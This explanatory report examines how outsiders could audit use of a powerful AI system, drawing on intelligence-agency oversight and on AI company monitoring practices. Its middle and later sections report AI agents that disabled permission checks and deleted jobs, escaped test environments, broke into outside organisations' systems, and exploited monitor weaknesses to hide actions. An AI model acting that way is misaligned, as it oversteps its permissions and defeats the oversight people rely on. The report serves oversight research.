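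That works only while the machine runs the approved software, which hardware attestation can help check. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the computer starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result, and an outsider compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. The keyholders can refuse to unlock the weights on any machine that fails the comparison. But attestation shows only which software is running, and that software may have flaws. It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, let them extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They said it could also undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Because the custodian's own staff can open its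 servers, outsiders would have to seal and inspect them.

Computing is harder to hide than a missing log entry, so an auditor can compare the log with metered machine time. If the custodian's 200 researchers send 4,000 questions a day, and each takes an average of 90 seconds on one machine, the log accounts for 100 machine-hours. If the meters show 112, then 12 hours are unexplained, enough for 480 questions. The auditor can only estimate how long each question should take. If her estimates are typically off by 20 percent, and the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, most of them cancel out and the day's total is off by about 0.3 hours, or 13 questions. She could therefore notice several dozen missing questions, but not a single missing question. If the meters read 1 percent low, they would also hide 40 questions every day.

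An auditor can compare the log with the meters machine by machine and minute by minute, because even 90 seconds of work on a machine that should be idle would stand out. Somebody other than the custodian has to control the meters. An insider facing this check would hide his question inside a large job, such as a test of thousands of questions. Because Scientist AI's answers are repeatable, the auditor can pick logged jobs at random, run them again, and see whether they use as much computing as the custodian claimed.

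Usage records don't detect a copy of the weights running somewhere else. The custodian therefore needs an inventory of every copy, including backups, retired versions, helpful-only versions and smaller models trained on the predictor's answers, and should encrypt each one under a split key. Restricting the ways weights can leave the building also helps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and setting its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

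A person can also carry an answer out in their head. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about sixteen years until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so a record of her access would have shown only an analyst reading files she was allowed to read. Many of the predictor's most valuable answers are easier to memorise than a document because they are short, such as "90 percent". A custodian can keep phones out of the room and give each reader a slightly different copy of a long answer, so that a leaked photograph identifies its source. But if someone memorises a short answer and it is used to buy shares, the record can only list who saw the answer beforehand.

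### What AI companies record about their own use

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) that outsiders should assume a company lacks full visibility into its internal AI use unless it specifically says otherwise. He worried mainly that the AI itself, which already wrote security-critical code and analysed safety tests, might sabotage this work. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything suspicious. He thought they would later need controls that could intervene during a session.

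Anthropic has since published the most detail, and much of it supports him. According to rud.is, one automatic monitor reads all the output, but not the prompts, of models that reason at length inside the company's usual agent programs. Another reads both prompts and output, but checks only 25 percent of the more consequential actions by coding agents, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. Researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. The company may keep records of more than its monitors read. If the second monitor picks requests at random, it would have about a 4 percent chance of reading at least one of 20 improper requests that an employee sent at the 0.2 percent rate, and over a 99 percent chance at the 25 percent rate. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's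 monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

One incident in the report left no record because Anthropic did not log the employee's use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Colleagues found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits it can't confirm this without a record. The company has added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

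In another case, Anthropic had the records but did not read them in time. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 logged evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (Fortune, 2026). According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic concedes that it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, and on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) cites the episode as evidence against the company's claim that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The logs still allowed a search three months later, unlike the deleted jobs. But Anthropic began that search after another company's disclosure, and a patient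 insider might never prompt such a disclosure.

By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, which is a different problem from employees doing so deliberately. The report disclosed a model, called Model 2, that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use only internally, so outsiders cannot detect its misuse themselves.

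OpenAI says it caught the misbehaviour of its long-running model because it had limited and monitored the model's internal use. To test the replacement monitor, it replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, which was possible only because it had kept enough information to reconstruct them. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. When the monitor detects suspicious activity, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue. That is sensible when the model is misbehaving, but if the user is misusing the model, the alert goes to the person responsible. A custodian's version would also have to alert someone else.

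METR examined internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, with access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). If a company can miss a few agents running on its own machines, it can also miss an employee asking a model a few unlogged questions.

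California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. They want each company to state whether it logs all interactions with its internal models, whether anyone looks for unusual patterns, and how many people can use versions with reduced filters. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

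### The record as a hazard

A complete record collects every dangerous answer in one place. If one question in a hundred is sensitive, 4,000 questions a day produce about 10,000 sensitive entries in a working year. Someone who stole those entries would not need the model's weights or the skill to ask the right questions. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had left internal files in a publicly accessible store, including material about an unreleased model.

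The custodian can reduce this danger by keeping only hashes in the main log and storing the sensitive text separately, under a key that several people must combine. It may not need to store the answers. If the predictor reliably gives the same output for the same input, a quorum could regenerate an old answer from the question, the model version and the settings, then check it against the stored hash. The custodian would then have to keep old versions of the weights, which are also worth stealing.

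Erasing the key to an entry makes its text unreadable but leaves its hash in the tree, so the log still passes the auditor's checks. This can protect privacy but can also destroy evidence, so each deletion needs approval and its own log entry. How long to keep the text depends on the type of misuse. Anthropic is moving towards keeping its customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, because cyber attacks and weapons work may show up only across many requests. Thirty days would not be enough to catch an insider who trades on one answer a month. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted.

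Researchers may also censor themselves if they know someone will read their questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Snowden's revelations about surveillance in June 2013. At a custodian, a safety researcher might hesitate to ask how bad a certain accident could be because the question would look terrible out of context. The loss is hard to measure because the record doesn't include questions that researchers decided not to ask.

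A promise not to use the record for appraisals or promotions would help, since the missile officers at Malmstrom cheated largely because their commanders used test scores that way. Reviewers could also read the questions without names until one gives them a reason to ask who wrote it. Anthropic says that only a small set of approved reviewers can read the customer conversations it retains, and that each access goes into a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't suppress. Researchers could reasonably expect the same protection for their own questions, even when the chief executive wants to read them.

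## Intelligence oversight and what it caught or missed

A usage record restrains a custodian's leaders only if someone they don't control reads it. US intelligence agencies have the longest experience with this kind of outside review. Their staff can search intercepted messages that nobody else may see, and for about fifty years judges, inspectors and members of Congress have had some power to check those searches. These overseers have caught many careless searches and some deliberate abuse, but they have been less effective when an agency misdescribed its own conduct.

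### Who watches, and what each can see

In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters, the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King, and the NSA had kept watch lists of American protesters. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees in both chambers. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to rule on spying inside the United States. It gave the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, and after the 11 September 2001 attacks it created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes.

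| Overseer | What it sees | What it can do | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency compliance staff | Search logs and systems, every day | Suspend access, report breaches | The agency's head |
| Inspectors general | Almost any file or employee in their agency | Investigate, report, refer cases to prosecutors | The president, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| FISA court | What the government files with it | Refuse or limit surveillance, demand changes | Congress, by impeachment |
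| Congressional committees | Secret briefings and documents | Hold hearings, change laws and budgets | Party leaders and voters |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Secret files on counterterrorism | Advise, publish reports | The president, though dismissed members dispute this |

Compliance staff see the most but are the easiest to overrule. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court are the hardest to pressure, because the Chief Justice picks them from federal judges who already have life tenure, but they usually hear only the government's side. Members of the congressional intelligence committees may learn of an abuse but be unable to tell voters. An inspector general can't order an agency to change anything and has to rely on embarrassing it. The Justice Department's inspector general did this by exposing the FBI's misuse of emergency letters to get telephone records.

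### One search, from keyboard to court

Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each person. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. Staff can search it by name, email address or telephone number, and extra protections apply when they search for an American.

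Suppose an FBI analyst suspects that a foreign spy has been emailing an American engineer and wants to run a search on the engineer's email address. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes the procedure. The analyst must have passed that year's training. The search system leaves out Section 702 data unless she chooses to include it. She marks the address as an American's and writes down the facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Unless the search could help avert a threat to life, an FBI lawyer must approve it, and she records the lawyer's name and the approval date in the system. If the engineer were a politician or a journalist, the analyst would also need the FBI deputy director's approval.

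The system records each search term, the date, and the searcher's identity and written reason. Every week, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division start checking the previous week's searches for information about Americans, and the FBI's own auditors check them too. The division must report any breach to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and to Congress. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI immediately suspends the access of anyone involved in a breach. Once a year the court reviews the search rules and how well staff have followed them, and it can refuse to approve the rules.

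These checks are close to the complete set that a custodian would want, but they have two weak points. The search system requires the lawyer's name but not the lawyer's own confirmation, and staff ran 49 searches without approval in the first year, 23 of them in the first two months. A system that waited for the lawyer's digital signature should have blocked these. The weekly audit covers only searches that the analyst has marked as concerning an American. When the division examined about 11,000 searches marked as foreign, it found 66 that were about Americans, more than half of them by one person using outdated guidance. At that rate, the full audit would miss about 600 searches about Americans for every 100,000 marked as foreign. A custodian that reviews only the questions its filter marks as sensitive would likewise miss any sensitive questions that the filter failed to mark.

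### The 278,000 improper searches

The FBI adopted most of these steps after years of failure. Until 2021 its systems searched Section 702 data by default, so staff often searched it without knowing. They could also run thousands of names in one "batch job" with a single justification. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practice broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

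The problem continued. In an April 2022 opinion, the court described more than 278,000 improper searches and warned that it might substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. Most of the searches dated from 2020 and early 2021. Staff had looked up people arrested in the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Justice Department auditors had reported the breaches to the court. Congress heard about the opinion the year before the public did, according to The Record.

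The FBI made staff opt in to Section 702 data, required a lawyer's approval for batch jobs, replaced a drop-down list of reasons with a free-text box, and introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. HSToday reports that the FBI's internal auditors found 96 percent of searches compliant after the main changes, up 14 points from their first audit. In the year to April 2025, the Justice Department found 127 breaches in 9,089 searches on Americans, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 37 resulted from typing errors, 13 left out a filter that would have narrowed the results, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. ODNI's compliance figure in March 2026 was 98.9 percent.

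The improvement is probably real, since the large batch jobs that caused much of the trouble have disappeared from the reports. But the inspector general did not judge any searches himself and relied on the department's lawyers, who had found the earlier breaches. He also would not declare the problem over after only one good year.

The FBI's published count of searches on Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they feared agents were no longer running searches they should run.

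### Staff who spied on their partners

Nearly all the FBI's breaches were mistakes. A letter from the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, to Senator Charles Grassley listed twelve confirmed cases of deliberate misuse at the NSA since the start of 2003 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013). In eight of them, the target was a current or former partner. One woman had the agency intercept a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone, and the interception recorded her husband. Another employee listened to the calls of foreign women over about five years. A member of the armed forces looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise.

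Reviews of the search logs uncovered four of the twelve cases, and the agency's compliance office reported a fifth. Another five came out through lie-detector tests or employees' own admissions. One case began when a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls and told a colleague. Ellard did not explain how the agency discovered the last.

A log review caught the man with the six email addresses only four days later, whereas another employee admitted in 2011 to a search he had made in 2004. Many of the searches that people later confessed to had probably left log entries too, but a reviewer who doesn't know an analyst's private life can't tell a girlfriend's foreign telephone number from a target's. Five of the twelve known offenders were caught because they confessed or took a lie-detector test. Others probably kept quiet, so twelve is a minimum.

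Punishment was weak. Seven of the twelve resigned or retired before the agency disciplined them. In two cases the agency could no longer tell whether it had referred the matter to the Justice Department, and Ellard's letter mentions no criminal prosecution. The heaviest penalties he lists were for two members of the armed forces, who were demoted and lost half their pay for two months.

### The telephone records that the court thought it controlled

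In 2006 the FISA court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA bulk records of Americans' calls, which showed who called whom but not what they said. Because nearly all the callers had nothing to do with terrorism, the court let analysts search the records only with a number they had reasonable, specific grounds to link to a terrorist group.

The Justice Department told the court in January 2009 that the NSA had been breaking this rule every day since the programme began. An automatic system compared incoming call records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested analysts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) noted in its order of 2 March that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard. The agency said some staff thought the rule covered only records already in its archive. The judge, Reggie Walton, replied that this "strains credulity",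 since it would let the NSA escape the rule by choosing where to store the data.

The NSA had also repeatedly told the court in its reports that the numbers on the list had met the standard. In August 2006 one of its lawyers sent colleagues a draft of the first report and asked them to make sure everything in it was true. Nobody corrected it, and the agency used versions of the same description in its reports until December 2008. The agency admitted that no single person had understood the whole technical system. Walton concluded that staff had broken the rules so often that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

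In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved numbers in five days without realising that they were using them. The NSA retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Even after these changes, two analysts ran another 280 unapproved numbers.

Walton let the collection continue but barred searches for intelligence unless the court approved each one or life was in immediate danger. The court lifted that requirement in September 2009, after the NSA had reviewed its systems. That same month the agency told the court about several more cases of mishandled data, according to Homan and Kincaid's (2014) summary of the case.

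The court received sworn statements and regular reports, but for more than two years it did not know how the system worked. Outside reviewers would be in a similar position if they had to rely on a custodian's description of its own software. They need an engineer who can test whether the filters and logs do what the custodian claims.

### The CIA and the Senate's investigators

In 2014 the CIA searched the files of one of its overseers, the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee was investigating the agency's detention and torture of terrorism suspects, and its staff worked in a building leased by the CIA, on computers the CIA had set up. The agency had agreed to stay out of the committee's part of the network, but its officers searched it when the agency suspected that the investigators had obtained an internal CIA review it had not meant to give them.

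The CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search in January 2014. That March Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said on the Senate floor that the agency might have broken the law, and Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate's computers. The CIA's inspector general reported in July that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly gained access to the committee's files or arranged for others to do so. He also found that a complaint the CIA had sent the Justice Department about the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The department brought no charges, and a review panel Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

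The CIA's inspector general acted as intended here by contradicting his own director in a dispute with Congress. But the CIA could spy on Congress's investigators because they worked on CIA computers. Outside auditors of an AI custodian should keep their notes on equipment the custodian can't reach, so that its leaders can't learn which records interest the auditors.

### What overseers found and what leaks revealed

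Oversight uncovered most of these breaches, but the public usually learned of them much later, and often only because somebody leaked something.

| What happened | How overseers learned of it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA staff spied on partners | Log reviews, admissions, a tip | Press reports, then the letter to Grassley, 2013 |
| Bulk collection of telephone records | The government asked the court for approval, 2006 | Edward Snowden's leak, June 2013 |
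| Daily breaches of the rules on those records | The government's report to the court, January 2009 | Official release after the leak, September 2013 |
| 278,000 improper FBI searches | Justice Department audits | Official release, May 2023 |
| CIA search of Senate files | The CIA told the committee, January 2014 | Press reports and Feinstein's speech, March 2014 |

The director of national intelligence released the 2009 order in September 2013, three months after Snowden's leak, while civil-liberties groups were suing for such documents. In an accompanying statement, Clapper (2013) argued that the documents showed the government's commitment to finding, correcting and reporting mistakes. Much of this is true. The government reported its own violations, a judge restricted the programme, and the NSA reviewed its systems. The FBI's record also supports him, and the Justice Department's inspector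 general credits oversight with bringing the improper searches to light.

Critics reply that every layer of oversight depends on what the watched agency reports. The court relied on the NSA's description, the Justice Department relies on the FBI's labels, and the inspector general relied on the department's judgements. Oversight of FBI assessments, which are inquiries the bureau can open without evidence of a crime, has the same weakness. Congress's audit office found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments (GAO, 2026). The bureau acknowledged that this probably undercounts breaches, but had not examined whether other tools could find more.

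Leaks also revealed that FISA judges had repeatedly approved bulk collection as lawful in secret, and that the intelligence committees had known about it. In March 2013 Clapper told Senator Ron Wyden in public that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without disclosing a secret. After the leaks, the privacy board concluded in January 2014 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it that year.

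Both readings fit the evidence because they describe different kinds of abuse. Intelligence oversight is fairly good at finding rule-breaking that leaves a log entry, particularly when managers don't want to hide it. It is much worse at questioning a use that the agency's leaders want and a few overseers have approved in secret. A custodian that shows its records only to a closed committee should expect the same weakness when the whole institution misuses the AI.

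### Removing the overseers

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the privacy board after they refused to resign. That left the board with one member, two short of the quorum it needs to act formally. That month he also dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without giving Congress the notice and detailed reasons the law requires. The Justice Department's inspector general kept his post, and his office later reviewed the FBI's searches.

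Two of the board members sued. Walton, who had written the 2009 order, heard the case in his ordinary court and ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. The statute gives members fixed terms but does not explicitly bar the president from dismissing them. Walton inferred that protection from the board's purpose, reasoning that it could hardly oversee the executive branch if the president could dismiss members for criticising that branch. The next day the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members of two other federal boards out of office while their cases continued. That summer an appeals court suspended Walton's ruling while the government appealed.

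Eight of the inspectors general also sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule gives Congress a month to object, but offers little protection if Congress does nothing.

The FBI's internal checks weakened too, without any dismissals. Its Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020 after the earlier failures, had more than a dozen vacant posts. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior leader, who resigned the next month. The law bars political appointees from approving searches about politicians and journalists. Dan Bongino, a broadcaster rather than a career FBI employee, became responsible for approving those searches when he was made deputy director that March. The FBI told the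 inspector general that he did not count as a political appointee because it had used its usual appointment process. Bongino declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because he had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

A custodian could write down who may dismiss its overseers, on what grounds, and who can reinstate them. The power to reinstate matters as much as the grounds, because Reyes found a clear breach but the inspectors general still lost their jobs.

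### Section 702 in late 2026

The compliance figures may also leave out a category of searches. The inspector general found in 2025 that a filtering tool in the FBI's main system generated searches that the bureau did not track. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes press reports of a secret ruling in which the FISA court criticised the government for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging these as searches. Such searches would escape both the audits and the published count. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches are compliant, but even if that is true of the logged searches, the figure can't cover the unlogged ones.

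The court issued that ruling on 17 March 2026, and the government missed a 13 September legal deadline to declassify it, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026), an article from a privacy campaign site. The ruling was still secret in mid-November, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the programme.

Section 702 expired in June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes the deadlock. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to extend the law to 2029, require monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American, and make it a crime to knowingly break the search rules. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. By late November some senior Democrats wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill before the new Congress met in January. Reform groups objected that this would prevent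 a separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans.

Expiry dates are one of the few ways Congress can force an agency to accept new rules, and it passed the 2024 checks on FBI searches as part of a renewal. But when the law lapsed, collection continued, because earlier court orders allow it until March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of foreign messages collected. A time limit on a custodian's permission to run its system would put more pressure on its leaders if keyholders outside the institution could refuse to unlock the weights once that permission expired.

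## What outside auditors can see of the system's use

The law lets Justice Department lawyers read the FBI's searches. AI companies face few such laws, so an external auditor (an outside body that examines and reports on the custodian's records and practices) usually sees only what the custodian agrees to show. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside teams work inside their offices, in one case with nearly the same access as staff. Those teams were there mainly to study how the models behave, but a custodian's auditor would also have to study what people ask a model to do.

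### Grades of access

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an auditor could see into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and descriptions of controls), operational (staff interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). An auditor looking for misuse of a predictor mainly needs access to the usage record and the people who produced it, and a custodian can grant her more or less access to both.

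| What the auditor gets | Misuse she could find | How the custodian could defeat her |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the custodian writes | What the custodian has noticed and admits | Leave things out |
| A sample of entries | Frequent misuse | Choose the sample for her |
| Search of the full record | Misuse connected with an outside event, such as a share trade | Keep the use out of the record |
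| Live observation | Workarounds and spoken orders | Wait until she leaves |
| Free interviews | Misuse that looks legitimate in the record | Frighten or coach the staff |

METR's review of four companies in February and March 2026 gave slightly stronger evidence than summaries would, because METR tested the models itself and read their raw reasoning. But METR learned how staff used AI largely from information the companies shared. It then wrote each company a private report, and the company approved what could be made public.

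An auditor can read real questions by sampling the log, but she should draw the sample herself, using random numbers the custodian can't predict. Otherwise the custodian could hand her 500 clean entries. Outside witnesses should hold the log's root hash before she picks any entries, or the custodian could rewrite the awkward ones after she names them.

An auditor who can search the full record of questions put to the system can start from an outside event. For example, if a small drug company's shares jump before its trial results come out, she can look up everyone who asked about the company in the previous month. But she will find only what she thinks to look for, and a question can look innocent to someone who doesn't know the person who asked it.

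Some misuse leaves a misleading entry in the usage record. For example, the chief executive might ask a researcher in person to type in a question about a rival. The record will then show the researcher's name and whatever purpose he wrote down. An auditor in the room might see this, and one who can talk to the researcher in private might hear about it later. Interviews work best when the auditor chooses whom to see, nobody from management attends, and the custodian never learns who said what.

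Checking how people use the system takes different skills from testing the system itself. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the controls around it, such as access, logging and monitoring. Ordinary security auditors can do much of the work of auditing controls, while auditing models requires scarce AI specialists. Audits of controls also stay valid longer, because people quickly find new ways around a model's training. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless find that outside reviews of AI companies mostly cover narrow technical questions and largely miss internal use of unreleased models.

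### How much of the record to read

Suppose that the record holds 10,000 questions, that five of them are improper, and that the auditor recognises an improper question on sight. She reads a random 5 percent, or 500 questions. Each improper question has a 95 percent chance of escaping her, so the chance that all five escape is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, and she finds at least one 23 percent of the time. If she reads a fraction f of the record and m questions are improper, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

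P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

To raise P to 95 percent when m is 5, the auditor has to read about 45 percent of the record, or 4,500 questions. At three minutes each, that takes 225 hours. A custodian whose 200 researchers together ask 4,000 questions a day fills such a record every two and a half days, so she would need more than eleven full-time readers to keep up.

A random 5 percent sample of questions is more likely to reveal repeated misuse than a single improper question. It has a 95 percent chance of including at least one question from an insider who asks sixty improper ones, but only a 5 percent chance of including the question of someone who needs a single answer to make a weapon or a large trade.

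These figures are optimistic because many improper questions look ordinary. If the auditor recognises only half of the improper questions she reads, she has a 12 percent chance of finding one in a 5 percent sample, and she would have to read 90 percent of the record to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Random sampling also breaks up sequences of related questions. If an insider splits a dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones, a 5 percent sample will contain only one of them on average. The auditor could instead pick ten of the 200 researchers at random and read everything they asked. Her chance of picking a lone misuser is only 5 percent, but if she picks him, she sees the whole sequence.

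Auditors of company accounts concentrate on the riskiest items, and the same method works here. Suppose five of 10,000 questions are improper, and a filter marks 1,000 of the 10,000 as risky because they concern weapons, listed companies or the custodian's rivals. If four of the five improper questions are among those marked, an auditor who randomly picks 400 marked questions and 100 others has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one improper question, compared with 23 percent if she picks all 500 at random from the full set.

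If the insider knows what the filter looks for and words all five questions to avoid it, her chance of being caught falls to 5 percent. On these numbers, targeting works better than random sampling unless insiders evade the filter about four times in five. The auditor should therefore write the filter herself and keep its rules secret from everyone at the custodian, including the people who maintain the log.

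### The Hugging Face review

Reading a large record is hard even when the company cooperates. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, according to Reuters. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

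The three outside auditors had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, according to Mother Jones.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but said that the final version left out nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Like any auditor who depends on invitations, they worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and they admitted that this worry influenced what they wrote and redacted.

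The investigators wanted to know what the agents had done and why, not whether an employee had misused them. Missing transcripts would hamper either inquiry. An auditor of the predictor could detect a gap sooner by checking the record against the witnesses' root and the metered machine time.

In an overlapping pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. Both were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. A person directing an agent might have used the same weakness to hide their own work. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its live safeguards,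 but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own.

### The September pledges

Embedded evaluators are teams from an external auditor that work inside an AI company for a period, with some of the access that staff have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, which he runs, to hosting such teams continuously, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The teams would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both finished models and the training process.

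Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside auditors desks, badges, company computers and the same permissions as the company's internal risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The auditors could talk to staff directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access.

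On 18 September Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and testing their safeguards. These tasks all concern the models, but Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators would be able to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models. It acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

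METR got much more access in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside evaluator. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

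METR is allowed to report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, which is broad enough to include misuse by staff. Neither account of the agreement makes clear whether METR can read what staff ask the models. Employee-like access would not be enough to audit executives anyway, because an ordinary employee has no right to read the chief executive's questions.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest American banks. By statute, an examiner of a national bank may look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, powers that METR lacks.

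Examiners who work inside banks have a mixed record. About 65 examiners from one regulator were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had stopped sending some of the office's regular reports and that the examiners had not noticed. The same year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She said she was dismissed for refusing to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

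### Who decides what becomes public

After the September pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. As late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

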